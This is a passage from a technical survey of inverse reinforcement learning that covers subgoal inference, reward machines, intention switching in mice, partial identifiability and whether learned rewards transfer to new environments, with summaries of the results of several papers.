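The recording rate also matters, because every reading counts as another customer. With η = 1, the prior odds against dividing the twenty steps into these two halves, rather than keeping them together, are about 920,000 to one. Recording the same walk at twice the rate raises those odds to about 1.4 trillion to one. A designer who changes the time step may therefore have to reset η as well as β to get the same subgoals.

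### Taking place and time into account

The Chinese restaurant process ignores where and when a step happened. If someone stumbles sideways during a straight walk, the model can't use the neighbouring steps to infer that this was an accident. Prediction suffers even more. If 70% of the recorded steps led to the desk, the model gives the desk a 70% probability at every new position, including one right beside the printer. A learner can instead follow the subgoals in the order the demonstrator reached them, as Michini and How also suggest, but Šošić and colleagues note that this doesn't work for separate recordings without a shared timeline.

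They replace the process with a version based on distance, measured as the expected number of steps from one state to another. In one form of their model, each state links to another state or to itself, and links between nearby states are more likely. States connected by a chain of links share a subgoal, so the learner can extend a subgoal to places the demonstrator never visited. This form suits people whose behaviour depends only on where they are. For people whose aims change, a second form links recorded steps that are close together in time, so someone can cross the same spot twice with different subgoals. The original model doesn't distinguish these two kinds of behaviour.

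Šošić and colleagues also found a fault in the softmax rule. In a grid with noisy movement, someone who keeps walking upwards bumps into the top wall and often ends up in a corner. Corners are therefore easy to reach and hard to leave, which raises their Q-values. When a demonstrator walked straight up the middle of the grid, the original model gave the corners and the top edge an unreasonably high probability of being the subgoal. Rescaling the Q-values in each state so that the worst action has a value of 0 and the best a value of 1 fixes this. With β = ln 10, the best action is then always ten times as probable as the worst, whatever the size of c. However, a choice with almost no consequences now counts as much as one with large consequences.

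Another change lets the learner work from positions alone. The original model needs a record of each action, but the new one can estimate the action from two successive positions if the effect of each action on the state is known.

To test prediction, Šošić and colleagues generated random environments with 100 states and ten actions, and placed rewards on some of the states. A simulated expert chose the best action 90% of the time. They measured how much value each learned policy lost compared with the best one. When few states had rewards, the old and new subgoal models both did much better than methods that infer a single reward. With denser rewards, the old model did much worse, even after the researchers extended it to give each new state the subgoal of the nearest recorded step. The new model still did better than all the other methods.

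That last result is surprising, because a dense reward violates the assumption that people head for a few subgoals. The model probably succeeds because it is flexible. In the extreme case, it can give every state its own subgoal and so reproduce any fixed rule for choosing actions. Its success shows that it can copy good behaviour from little data, but not that its subgoals resemble the true reward.

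The evidence on locating subgoals comes from a robot arm that a person guided by hand through eight sets of movements. The researchers divided each recording into segments themselves and took the end of each segment as the true subgoal. The time-based model's error was more than 70% lower on average than the original model's, and in most cases it was about the width of a grid cell, one centimetre. The comparison depends on the researchers' division of the movements, which they describe as somewhat subjective near the switching points.

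### How people infer subgoals

People also infer subgoals from watching others, and a model of this kind predicts their conclusions well. Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2016), in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, showed 29 online participants the paths of workers in a simulated warehouse. Each worker had a list of one to three items to collect on the way to a delivery point. Workers could also pick up other items, but only if this added no steps. For each of 22 jobs, participants saw eight paths and had to infer the number of lists and their contents.

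Some paths included a detour to an item, which means that the item was almost certainly on the list. The model assigns a penalty of 2 to each step and uses β = 6. A step in the wrong direction adds 4 to the total penalty, counting the step back, so it is e²⁴, or about 26 billion, times less probable than a step in the right direction.

Other jobs had only efficient paths, and participants had to judge whether the workers had passed an item by coincidence. If an item lies on one of three equally short routes, a worker who doesn't need it will pass it a third of the time. Eight workers would all pass it by chance about once in 6,600 cases.

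The model uses the Chinese restaurant process, but its customers are whole paths rather than single steps, and each table has a full list of items. Nakahashi and colleagues compared its predictions with the share of participants who chose each list:

| Model | Correlation with participants |
|---|---|
| Groups paths that share a list | 0.973 |
| Infers a list for each path separately | 0.644 |
| Takes every item on a path as intended | 0.495 |
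| Counts how many paths contain a list | 0.267 |

In one job, all the paths included item 5 along with various other items. Participants and the grouping model inferred that the list contained only item 5, while the other models added more lists than the paths required. So people seem to look for the smallest set of subgoals that explains several demonstrations together.

The correlation of 0.973 is partly due to the design, since each job had 63 possible lists and most would have been implausible to anyone. But the other models did much worse on the same lists. Participants also knew beforehand that workers followed lists, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would divide up unfamiliar behaviour the same way.

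Nakahashi and colleagues then simulated a helper that watched a worker, guessed which items were on the list, and fetched one of them. With only a few earlier paths to learn from, the helper that used the grouping model did almost as well as one that knew the true lists.

### When a reward depends on what came before

In the warehouse, a worker who passes the delivery point before collecting the items has not finished the job. A robot learning such a task needs a reward that takes the order into account. *HIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a small grid in which a narrow passage connects two places, "0" and "1". A program receives the reward at "1" only if it has already been to "0". In the passage, it should head for "0" if it hasn't been there yet and for "1" if it has. A reward that depends only on position has the same value in both cases, so it cannot express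 this rule.

HIRL, short for hierarchical inverse reinforcement learning, solves this by adding a record of completed subgoals to the state. For two subgoals, the record can be 00, 10 or 11. It can't be 01, because a subgoal counts only once the program has completed the ones before it. A task with k subgoals therefore has at most k + 1 times as many states as before, far fewer than if the state contained everything that had happened so far. The process is again Markov, so ordinary methods of reward inference apply. Krishnan and colleagues use maximum entropy inference with the reward

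$$R(s,a,v) = \theta_f \cdot f(s,a) + \theta_s \cdot v$$

where f(s,a) is a list of features such as position and speed, v is the record of completed subgoals, and the learner infers the weights θ. The feature weights are the same at every stage of the task. Once the program completes a subgoal, it collects that subgoal's weight at every later step, so with a positive weight it gains by completing the subgoal early. HIRL finds the subgoals themselves from changes in the demonstrator's motion.

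In the main experiment, a simulated car had to park between two others within 200 time steps, with random disturbances to its steering. From five demonstrations, HIRL found two subgoals: putting the car in the right position and turning it to the right angle before reversing. After 1,250 attempts, a program trained with the inferred reward parked successfully 93% of the time, compared with 60% for a program whose inferred reward had no subgoals.

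The gap was larger when Krishnan and colleagues hid the car's velocity from the program. The car can be at similar positions and angles while pulling forward and backing in, but it has to steer differently in each case. After 2,000 attempts, the program with subgoals succeeded 86% of the time and the one without them less than 10%.

### Better memory or a better reward

HIRL gives the program a memory of its progress and also infers a reward that uses this memory. Krishnan and colleagues tested a simpler method that lets us separate the effects of these two changes. It uses the same subgoals and memory, but instead of inferring a reward, it gives the program a penalty equal to its squared distance from the next subgoal. The table gives the highest success rate during training with velocity hidden, followed by the area under the learning curve, which is larger when a program learns faster.

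| | Reward set by the designers | Reward inferred from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| No memory of subgoals | 31% (area 27) | 44% (area 33) |
| Memory of subgoals | 93% (area 123) | 96% (area 334) |

Nearly all of the improvement in success came from the subgoals and the memory, which added 62 percentage points with a designed reward and 51 with an inferred one. Once the program had them, inferring the reward added only 2 points, but it made learning much faster, as shown by the area, which was 2.7 times as large. The comparison in the left column does not test memory alone, because the distance penalty also guides the program towards each subgoal.

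The results differed in other tasks. The simpler method did slightly better than HIRL on both measures when a program had to collect a reward in a second room and return to its starting point. In swinging up a two-link pendulum, memory with the distance penalty was no better than an inferred reward without memory (91% and 92%), while the combination reached 99%.

Krishnan and colleagues also built two tasks in which they expected subgoals not to help. The first was a maze with only one route to the exit, which ordinary reward inference already reveals. Adding subgoals made learning 60% slower, because the program had more states to learn about and no new information. In the second, a player tilts a table to roll a ball past obstacles. HIRL treated every bounce as a new subgoal, and the area under its learning curve was smaller than for ordinary inference (8.3 compared with 10.9). But it succeeded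 72% of the time, compared with 42% for ordinary inference, so dividing a task too finely can slow learning and still lead to a higher success rate than not dividing it at all.

### Reward machines

A record that can only fill up in a fixed order cannot describe every task. The guard's round starts again after the last room, and some tasks have alternative routes or irreversible mistakes. These cases can be described with a reward machine, a diagram of nodes and arrows that tracks a person's progress through a task. Each place in the environment has a label, such as "A" for one room and "B" for another. When the person enters a place, the machine follows the arrow with that label to the next node and gives the reward attached to the arrow. HIRL's record corresponds to a machine whose nodes form a single line.

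For a patrol of rooms A, B, C and D, the machine has four nodes, one for each room the guard may need to visit next. Entering room B moves the machine forward if the guard has just been to A, and has no effect otherwise. The arrow for D leads back to the first node, so the patrol can repeat forever.

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) shows how to infer such a machine without seeing the rewards or the current node. Suppose a guard standing in the same spot tends to go left after visiting A, and right after visiting A and then B. The two histories must have led to different nodes, because the guard's behaviour depends only on the position and the node. The algorithm collects all pairs of histories that lead to different behaviour in the same position. It searches for the machine with the fewest nodes that assigns the two histories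 in each pair to different nodes, then infers the rewards by a standard method, treating the position and the node together as the state.

They prove that histories of at most |S|u² steps are enough, where |S| is the number of states in the environment and u is the maximum number of nodes in the machine. Two candidate machines running side by side can be in at most u² pairs of nodes, so a longer history must return to an earlier combination of state and nodes. Cutting out the loop leaves a shorter history that distinguishes the machines equally well. For the patrol, with 16 positions and four nodes, the limit is 256 steps, but the algorithm found the correct machine from histories of six steps.

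The result guarantees a machine that leads to the same behaviour as the true one, but not necessarily the true one itself. In one example, a robot has to stack blocks in a certain order and avoid a forbidden arrangement. If it succeeds, it receives a reward of 1 at every later step. If it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it receives 0.2 once and then nothing. In both cases its later actions don't affect its reward, so it moves at random, and an observer cannot tell the two outcomes apart from what it does next. More than 1,000 machines with four nodes fit this behaviour. The algorithm selects the smallest machine that fits, which has three nodes and must use the same node for success and failure. Favouring coarse descriptions can therefore remove a distinction that matters to the person who set the task.

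Shehab and colleagues also assume that the learner knows the probability of every action in every position after every history up to the required length, which is more than a few demonstrations provide. They leave learning from a limited number of demonstrations to future work. The designer must also choose the labels. If two rooms have the same label, no machine can give them different roles.

### Rewards that switch over time

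What an animal seeks can change from one minute to the next. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) assumes that an animal has a small number of intentions, each with its own reward function. At each step, the animal keeps its current intention or switches to another, with fixed probabilities. The learner estimates which intention was active at each step, then infers a reward function for each intention from the steps that probably belong to it, and repeats both calculations until the estimates stop changing.

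The researchers applied the method to recordings of mice that moved freely through a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points and a single source of water. For ten mice with restricted access to water, a model with two intentions scored best on a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters. Under the intention the researchers called "thirsty", the mice took the best route to the water, and under "tired" they went back to the entrance and stayed there. Ten mice that had not been short of water also had two intentions, but they wandered around the labyrinth instead of heading for the water.

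The method predicted withheld paths better than an earlier one in which the reward changes smoothly over time, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that animals switch between intentions abruptly. But the two methods also infer rewards differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abrupt switching. In a simulated grid, the new method predicted better even when both used a single, unchanging intention. The difference in how they infer rewards may therefore explain some of the new method's advantage in the labyrinth.

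Šošić and colleagues point out that behaviour can also appear to change over time when the observer's description of the state leaves something out. A mouse that drinks and then leaves may have had the same reward function throughout, one in which water is valuable only when the mouse is thirsty. If the state included thirst, a single reward function would be enough, just as HIRL's record of completed subgoals makes one reward function enough for an ordered task.

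The number of intentions depends partly on the researchers. In a second experiment, nine mice chose between two water spouts, only one of which gave water, and the correct spout changed after a mouse had chosen well for a while. The statistical criterion supported either two or three intentions. Zhu and colleagues chose three because they were easier to interpret biologically:

| Intention | Typical behaviour | Correct choices |
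|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Stays after a reward and switches after an error | 86% |
| Disengaged | Tends to stay after a reward and chooses at random after an error | 64% |
| Exploration | Switches whatever happened last time | 56% |

With two intentions, at least two of these patterns would have had to share a reward function. Zhu and colleagues see letting researchers set the number of intentions as an advantage over models that determine it automatically, because researchers can choose the level of abstraction that suits their question. The number of intentions in their results therefore reflects this choice as well as the behavior of the mice.

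Students' aims may change as they learn, and their choices are often poor. Islam, Debnath and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Evolving Rewards*, studied 244 undergraduates who used a tutoring program for probability over five semesters. For ten of the twelve problems, students chose whether to solve the problem alone, work on it with the program or read a worked solution. Their method, HALIDE, divides each student's session into segments, learns a policy for each type of segment and infers a high-level reward from the results. It then uses this reward to improve the segments and repeats the process, so the segments and the reward depend on each other.

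HALIDE also gives more weight to students who learned more, as measured by tests before and after the problems. Islam and colleagues trained it on data from earlier semesters and used it to predict students' choices in a later one. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Method | Students in the training data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for the whole session | High learning gains only | 0.695 |
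| Adaptation of HIRL | High learning gains only | 0.602 |
| THEMES, an earlier version of HALIDE | High learning gains only | 0.742 |
| One policy for the whole session | All | 0.723 |
| HALIDE with equal weights | All | 0.716 |
| HALIDE | All | 0.782 |

Dividing the sessions did not help by itself. THEMES did better than a single policy, but the adaptation of HIRL did worse, and HALIDE had no advantage over a single policy when all students counted equally. HALIDE did better only when it combined the division with the weights. The evidence for this is limited, because there were only four rounds of testing and HALIDE's lead was statistically clear only over the weaker methods.

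The weights also change what the inferred reward means. A student whose learning gain is one standard deviation above average might have a weight of 0.73, while a student one standard deviation below average might have a weight of 0.27. This weighting makes sense for a tutoring program that should recommend good choices, but it is less suitable for finding out what students want. If a student reads worked solutions to finish early and learns little from them, HALIDE gives those choices little weight, even if they were deliberate.

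## What each description leaves undetermined, and whether the reward transfers

Several rewards usually explain a demonstration equally well, no matter how the learner divides it. Skalse and Abate call this partial identifiability. The problem would remain even if the learner knew exactly how the person plans, so it adds to the difficulty of separating habits from preferences.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the set of rewards that fit the evidence the "feasible set". They point out that most existing methods in effect pick an arbitrary member of this set and plan as if it were the true reward. Skalse and Abate prove that this does no harm under the standard behavioural models, as long as the reward is used in the environment where it was learned. They also show that the reward is not guaranteed to work well in a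 new environment. This is a serious limitation because people often infer a reward, rather than copy the behaviour, in the hope that it will transfer.

### Differences that appear when the environment changes

The best-known way to change a reward without changing behaviour is potential shaping. It gives each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for every step:

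$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the potential is 5 when the cupboard is open and 0 otherwise. Opening the cupboard then earns an extra 4.5, and leaving that state on the next step loses 5, which is 4.5 after discounting, so the two cancel. Shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s). The Boltzmann formula depends only on the differences between those Q-values, so the choice probabilities stay the same. A learner therefore cannot tell whether the person enjoys opening the cupboard and dislikes moving on, or doesn't care about either.

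This ambiguity is harmless even in a new environment, because the additions cancel along every path. Other differences between rewards have no effect in the original environment but matter elsewhere. Skalse and Abate note that replacing a reward that depends on the next state with its average over next states gives an equivalent reward only for one particular transition function. Suppose a person can take the stairs, which are worth 1, or wait for a lift that comes promptly half the time. A reward of 4 for a prompt lift and 0 for a late one has the same average as a reward of 2 in both cases, so waiting is better under either reward. In a building where the lift is prompt only one time in ten, the averages are 0.4 and 2, so the stairs are better under the first reward and waiting is better under the second.

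The discount factor matters too. If the potential of the open cupboard is 100 and a planner uses a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.9, the gain of 90 and the loss of 100 no longer cancel, leaving a penalty of 5 for passing through a state that has no real penalty. Because a potential can be arbitrarily large, a small mismatch can produce an error of any size. Skalse and Abate find that even mild mistakes about the discount factor or the transition function can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. A learner that counts a ten-step routine as one step makes such a mistake.

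### Moving reward around inside a routine

A learner that models only choices between options leaves more of the reward undetermined than potential shaping alone would. Suppose the option of fetching a mug has three steps: opening the cupboard, taking out the mug and carrying it to the kettle. Each step has a reward of −1, without discounting. Rewards of −3, 0 and 0 have the same total, so the option has the same value and the learner's model fits the observed choices equally well.

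Suppose a paper cup stands by the kettle, and using it has a total reward of −1. With β = 1, both versions of the reward predict that the person will fetch a mug 12% of the time. In a new kitchen the mugs are on an open shelf, which removes the first step. Fetching one is now worth −2 under the first version and 0 under the second, so the predicted chances of fetching a mug are 27% and 73%. A robot that wrongly plans with the second version will therefore fetch a mug instead of using the paper cup.

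Potential shaping can also turn (−1, −1, −1) into (−3, 0, 0), with a potential of −2 after the first step and −1 after the second. This shaping also changes the rewards for other actions. The reward for using the paper cup once the cupboard is open rises from −1 to +1, which preserves its true advantage of 1 over continuing with the mug. An option-level learner doesn't need that adjustment, because its model includes no decisions while the cupboard is open. A flat learner could rule out the version that leaves the paper cup's reward at −1 if its data often showed the person giving up at the open cupboard.

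An option with k steps has one total reward, which leaves the learner free to choose k − 1 of the step rewards. Demonstrations in a second environment can determine some of these. If the learner also watches the person in the kitchen with the open shelf, it can infer totals of −3 and −2, so opening the cupboard must have a reward of −1. Theorists have applied the same idea to whole environments. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) describes an earlier guarantee that a reward will transfer if the learner has two experts with the same reward but different transition laws. The guarantee assumes full access to the experts' policies, which a handful of recordings doesn't provide.

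When no second environment is available, Lazzati and Metelli propose planning for the worst reward in the feasible set. In the mug example, suppose the learner knows that no step has a positive reward. Fetching a mug from the open shelf is then worth between −3 and 0. Always fetching one could lose 2 compared with the best choice, and always using the paper cup could lose 1. Fetching a mug a third of the time limits the expected loss to at most two thirds. They call this remaining loss the uninformativeness of the evidence for the task at hand. Here the loss comes from recording only the choice of option, since it would be zero if the learner knew the reward of each step.

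### Credit for incidental movements

Modelling every step reduces this freedom, but the learned reward may then include incidental details of how the person moved. For example, recorded joint angles may show that a person always bends their elbow at 90 degrees when lifting a mug. If the learned reward favours that angle, a robot with a longer arm will either hold its elbow the same way for no reason or fail to reach the mug.

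*Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (Gui and Doshi, 2025) illustrates the problem with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. When two of its legs stop working, the others have to move differently, but the torso still travels in much the same way. A reward based on leg positions will suit one injury and not another, while a reward based on the torso could suit both. The paper's method, TraIRL, uses demonstrations by robots with different injuries to learn which information to keep. One network, shared by all the robots, compresses each state into a short summary, and a separate network for each robot reconstructs the full state from it. Training also increases the difference between the summaries of expert and non-expert behaviour, and the reward depends only on the summary.

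Each reward was learned from 50 demonstrations of two source tasks, and a new policy was then trained in a target task using only that reward. The table gives the new policy's average true reward. Half Cheetah is a simulated two-legged runner with one leg disabled in each source task.

| Target task | Expert | TraIRL | Best of three other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah, both legs working | 6,420 | 5,835 | 4,513 |
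| Ant, legs 1 and 3 disabled | 3,369 | 2,918 | 2,585 |
| Ant, legs 0 and 2 disabled | 3,591 | 3,157 | 2,618 |

On the four source tasks, TraIRL beat the strongest other method twice and lost to it twice. Its advantage appeared only when the body changed, as one would expect if the summary left out details of particular legs. The new policies started from scratch, so this result tests the reward, not a reused skill. TraIRL makes the description coarser by dropping features of the state, but it still works one time step at a time and has no options or subgoals.

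A coarse reward can also lack something the new task needs. Gui and Doshi learned a reward from a simulated robot arm that fed a person, and used it to train the arm to scratch an itch. Both tasks require the arm to move precisely to a target on or near the person, and the learned reward helped with that movement. But the targets differ, so the researchers added a bonus for reaching the new one. With the same bonus for every method, TraIRL's policy scored −3.8, compared with −10.1 for the next best and −1.2 for an expert.

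### Learning a reward for each option

Several methods keep a reward for every step but let it depend on the option the person is following. The same hand movement can then have one reward as part of "get a mug" and another as part of "put away the dishes".

Hwang, Lee and Hwang (2019), in *Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the assumption that the expert cannot improve by making small changes. If that is true, slightly altering how an option acts, or when it stops, leaves the expected total reward unchanged to a first approximation. These two conditions give linear equations for the possible Q-values. The method then turns the Q-values into rewards with a version of potential shaping in which the potential χ depends on the option ω:

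$$R'_\omega(s,a) = R_\omega(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\chi(s',\omega) - \chi(s,\omega)$$

Many rewards satisfy the equations. The method favours those under which the expected total reward falls most steeply as the policy moves away from the expert's. A steeper fall makes a reward easier to learn from, but it is not evidence that the expert has that reward.

Letting the potential depend on the option also weakens the guarantee that shaping leaves the best actions unchanged. Suppose the open cupboard has a potential of 5 under "get a mug" and 0 under "put away the dishes", with no discounting. Someone who arrives under the first option and then switches to the second gains 5 and never loses it. This shaping preserves the best actions within an option, but it can change which option is best. The formula also averages over next states using the original transition probabilities,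 so the result may fail for the same reason as the reward for waiting for a lift.

Hwang and colleagues tested transfer in a grid of four connected rooms, where each move fails a third of the time. They inferred a reward from 50 demonstrations with the goal in a corner of the lower right room, then moved the goal to random places in that room. Before training a new policy, they combined the option rewards into one, weighting each by the probability that the expert would choose that option. They mixed this reward with the ordinary reward for the new task. Training was fastest when the inferred reward had a weight of 0.8, and a reward from maximum entropy inference did not help.

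Since the ordinary reward already identified the new goal, the inferred reward mainly had to guide the program towards the right part of the grid. The test also doesn't show that options were responsible for the benefit. The natural comparison was compatible reward inverse reinforcement learning, the flat method that this one extends, but Hwang and colleagues used maximum entropy inference and another method instead. The transition probabilities stayed the same, so the test could not reveal the weakness in the formula.

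Venuto, Precup and colleagues (2020), in *oIRL*, build on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a flat method in which two networks compete. A discriminator tries to distinguish the expert's steps from the program's, and the program is rewarded for steps that look like the expert's. oIRL has a discriminator for each option, which scores a step by

$$f_\omega(s,s') = r_\omega(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

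The last two terms are potential shaping, with the estimated state value V as the potential. They are meant to absorb the effects of the environment, so that the reward r_ω depends only on the state. Unlike Hwang and colleagues' potential, V is the same for all options, so it still cancels when the program switches between them.

*oIRL* concludes from its convergence analysis that each option's reward approaches the one true reward plus a constant. The rewards would then differ only in their constants, which contain no information about what the expert wants. These constants can mislead a planner, since an option whose constant is 0.1 higher than another's gains an extra unit of reward over ten steps. If separate rewards help in practice, it is probably because each network has a simpler part of the behaviour to learn.

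Venuto and colleagues trained policies in one environment and ran them in another. In some tests the ant's legs doubled in length ("Big Ant") or one leg became shorter ("Amputated Ant"). In others, the gap in a row of lava moved from the middle of a room to the right, or a barrier in a maze moved. These are the average true rewards:

| New environment | AIRL, no options | oIRL, 2 options | oIRL, 4 options | Trained on the true reward |
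|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Ant | −11.6 | 4.7 | −1.7 | 142.9 |
| Amputated Ant | 134.3 | 122.6 | 167.1 | 335.4 |
| Lava crossing | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Flower maze | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Big Ant in a maze | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Amputated Ant in a maze | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Big Ant pushing a block | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Amputated Ant pushing a block | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.86 |

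The versions with options did better than AIRL in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The gains were large when the ant had to push a block out of the way before going to the goal, a task with obvious parts. More options were not always better, and the scores have no error ranges, so the small differences may be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues also extend AIRL, to hierarchical adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (H-AIRL). Its reward depends on the state, the action, the previous option and the new option, so switching between options can itself earn a reward. Another term in the objective encourages the choice of option to be closely linked to the movements around it. Without this term, the program may learn a single policy that doesn't depend on the options. Removing it reduced the average score from 3,502 to 1,841 for a simulated hopping robot, from 4,354 to 3,951 for a walking one, and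 from 114 to 82 for an ant that had to push a block aside.

These scores come from three training runs on the tasks the expert demonstrated, and Chen and colleagues report no transfer test. Their reward would also be hard to transfer by itself, because calculating it requires knowing which option is active. A program in a new environment would therefore need the learned options as well as the reward.

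### The reward or the reused policy

*oIRL* reused the finished policy in the new environment, which it calls direct policy transfer, so its results do not show that the learned reward transfers. The reward guided the policy's learning in the original environment but was not used in the new one. A wrong reward that happened to produce a robust gait would have scored as well as the right one. The benefit could also come entirely from the policy's structure, because a policy that has learned walking and pushing as separate options may cope better when only one of them is disturbed.

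An experiment to distinguish these explanations would need four conditions, pairing each reward, flat or option-based, with either a new policy or reused options. If the option-based reward helped a new policy, the benefit must come from the reward. If it helped only when paired with the reused options, the benefit would more likely come from the policy. Krishnan and colleagues used a similar design to compare subgoal memory with inferred rewards, but within a single task.

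None of the three option methods has been tested this way. Hwang and colleagues trained a new policy, so the benefit they found did come from the reward, but they kept the dynamics the same. It is therefore unknown whether a reward learned with options stays correct when actions have different effects.

*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) offers newer and better evidence about dividing a task in time, though its method uses stages instead of options. The paper first shows a limit of the earlier TraIRL. In four simulated robots, TraIRL's policies collected 96% to 98% of the expert's reward when only the dynamics changed, but 50% to 57% when the learner had seen both the dynamics and the goal before, but never together.

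ConTraIRL learns two summaries of each state, one for the dynamics and one for the goal. It takes the expert's average dynamics summary from demonstrations with the same dynamics and the average goal summary from demonstrations with the same goal. The reward measures how closely the program's current state matches both averages at the same stage of the task. For a runner, the stages might be standing, walking and running, and the environment provides these labels. Gui and colleagues tested what happened when they removed parts of the method. The table gives the share of the expert's reward collected in new combinations:

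| | Ant | Half Cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Without matching by stage | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| One summary instead of two | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Here the researchers changed only how the reward was learned, so reused options cannot explain the difference. Matching by stage improved the results by 6 to 11 percentage points. Separating the goal from the dynamics had a much larger effect, which suggests that for these robots the choice of features mattered more than how the task was divided in time.

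However, the transfer also relied on data from the new environment, where the learner saw 20% of the states from one expert recording. With 10% of the states, the Half Cheetah result fell from 0.95 to 0.53, and with 5% it fell to 0.27. With none, ConTraIRL and the three methods it was compared with all scored 0.06 or less. TraIRL had needed no target demonstrations in the earlier experiments, where the running goal stayed the same.

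### Learning from varied demonstrations

Coarser descriptions are not the only protection against incidental details. If mugs appear in different places and the arm starts in different positions, a learner can discover that no particular elbow angle goes with success. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, combine a few demonstrations of a new task with many demonstrations of related tasks. Their method, MPG, works with single time steps and has no options. Its reward has two parts:

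$$R(s,a,s') = d(s,a) + \lambda\,[p(s) - p(s')]$$

The first part, d, is the output of a discriminator that receives a demonstration of a task, a state, and an action, and estimates whether an expert at that task would take that action in that state. It learns from matching and mismatched examples across all the tasks, and from the program's own attempts, which count as mismatches. The second part uses p, an estimate of how many steps separate a state from the nearest expert state, to reward the program for getting closer.

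If there is no discounting and p stays fixed, the second part is potential shaping with potential −λp. It helps the program recover from a mistake without changing which policy is best. (With discounting, a small penalty remains for being far from the expert's states.) The discriminator therefore has to capture what the task requires, while the shaping term can be specific to one environment. This division uses the same ambiguity that prevents a learner from identifying a unique reward.

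MPG succeeded 81.2% of the time on average across nine navigation and manipulation tasks with varying starting positions or layouts. It had the highest success rate on eight of them, and on average it scored 24.7 percentage points higher than the best of nine other methods on each task. On the ninth task, a maze with a fixed layout, an older method that rewards progress towards the goal reached 96.0% and MPG reached 94.1%. Liu and Zhang also found that the results were worse when they used either part of the reward alone or left out the related tasks.

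Varied data alone was not enough. A version of AIRL that also learned from the related tasks succeeded only 26.1% of the time. MPG's advantage also depended on how few demonstrations there were. With 200 demonstrations of the target task, MPG averaged 85% on five tasks, compared with 70% for three standard methods.

These results show that MPG can handle new layouts of a task, and that a reward for single steps need not be tied to one arrangement of objects. They don't show that a finished reward will work elsewhere, because MPG continues to learn its reward while the program trains in the target environment. The tasks were mostly short, such as opening a drawer or pulling a lever. On block stacking, one of the few that required a sequence of distinct steps, MPG succeeded 61.6% of the time. Liu and Zhang suggest that doing better may require a more sophisticated reward or a better learning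 algorithm.

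## Finding the boundaries between actions in motion and video

ConTraIRL's stage labels came from its simulator, and Šošić and colleagues divided their robot recordings by hand. Without either, a reward-learning method needs another way to determine where one action ends and the next begins. It can detect changes in the motion or the picture, copy the boundaries that people mark in video, or use a reward it has already learned. These sources often disagree, and a reward for reaching the end of a segment depends on where that end is.

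### Changes in motion

HIRL found its two parking subgoals with a method called transition state clustering. Krishnan and colleagues assume that the important events in a physical task, such as touching an object, usually coincide with a change in how things move. They model the motion within a segment with a single linear rule:

$$x_{t+1} = A_i x_t + \text{noise}$$

Here x_t is the list of features, such as joint angles, at step t, and the matrix A_i stays the same until the segment ends.

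Suppose a hand reaches for a mug 50 cm away and covers a fifth of the remaining distance at each step. Its next position, in centimetres from its starting point, is 0.8 times its current position plus 10. (A feature that always equals 1 lets the matrix handle the constant.) The hand then carries the full mug back more carefully, covering a tenth of the remaining distance at each step, so its next position is 0.9 times its current one. On a graph of next position against current position, each movement forms a straight line, and the points switch from one line to the other when the hand picks up the mug.

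The algorithm finds such changes in four steps:

1. It takes a short window of consecutive states at each time step of every demonstration.
2. It fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to all the windows together. Each Gaussian corresponds to one linear rule, because it makes the expected next state a linear function of the current one. The fitting procedure also chooses the number of Gaussians.
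3. It assigns each window to its most probable Gaussian, and marks a switch wherever consecutive windows belong to different ones.
4. It collects the states at which switches happened in all the demonstrations and fits a second mixture to them. Each Gaussian in this mixture is a subgoal, and its centre and spread determine which states count as reaching it.

If everyone picks up the mug in about the same place, their switches form a tight cluster there. Someone who stops to scratch their nose adds a switch somewhere else. Krishnan and colleagues are interested in switches that recur across demonstrations, but their published algorithm has no rule for discarding a cluster that comes from a single demonstration. Users who don't add one risk making nose-scratching a subgoal.

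The model suits a demonstrator who steers towards one target at a time and picks a new target once they are close enough. It misses any change of intention that leaves the motion unchanged. If someone carrying a mug to the kettle decides to make coffee instead of tea, their hand continues along the same path, so the model detects no switch until they reach for the coffee jar. The opposite error happened with the ball on the tilting table, where each bounce changed the motion but not the player's aim.

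*VidParse* (Gupta, Kambhamettu and colleagues, 2026) looks for changes in first-person video instead. For each frame, a pretrained network converts the area around the hands and the objects they touch into a list of numbers. The program then compares all the frames in a short, recent window with one another. Frames on the same side of a boundary resemble one another but differ from those on the other side, so the boundary score is the similarity within each half of the window minus the similarity between the halves, with more weight on frames near the middle.

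The program marks a boundary where this score peaks above a threshold, as long as a minimum gap has passed since the last boundary. Raising the threshold or the minimum gap tends to produce fewer, longer segments, so both control granularity. The method assumes that an action looks much the same from start to finish, which is truer of chopping than of making a sandwich.

### Labelling every frame

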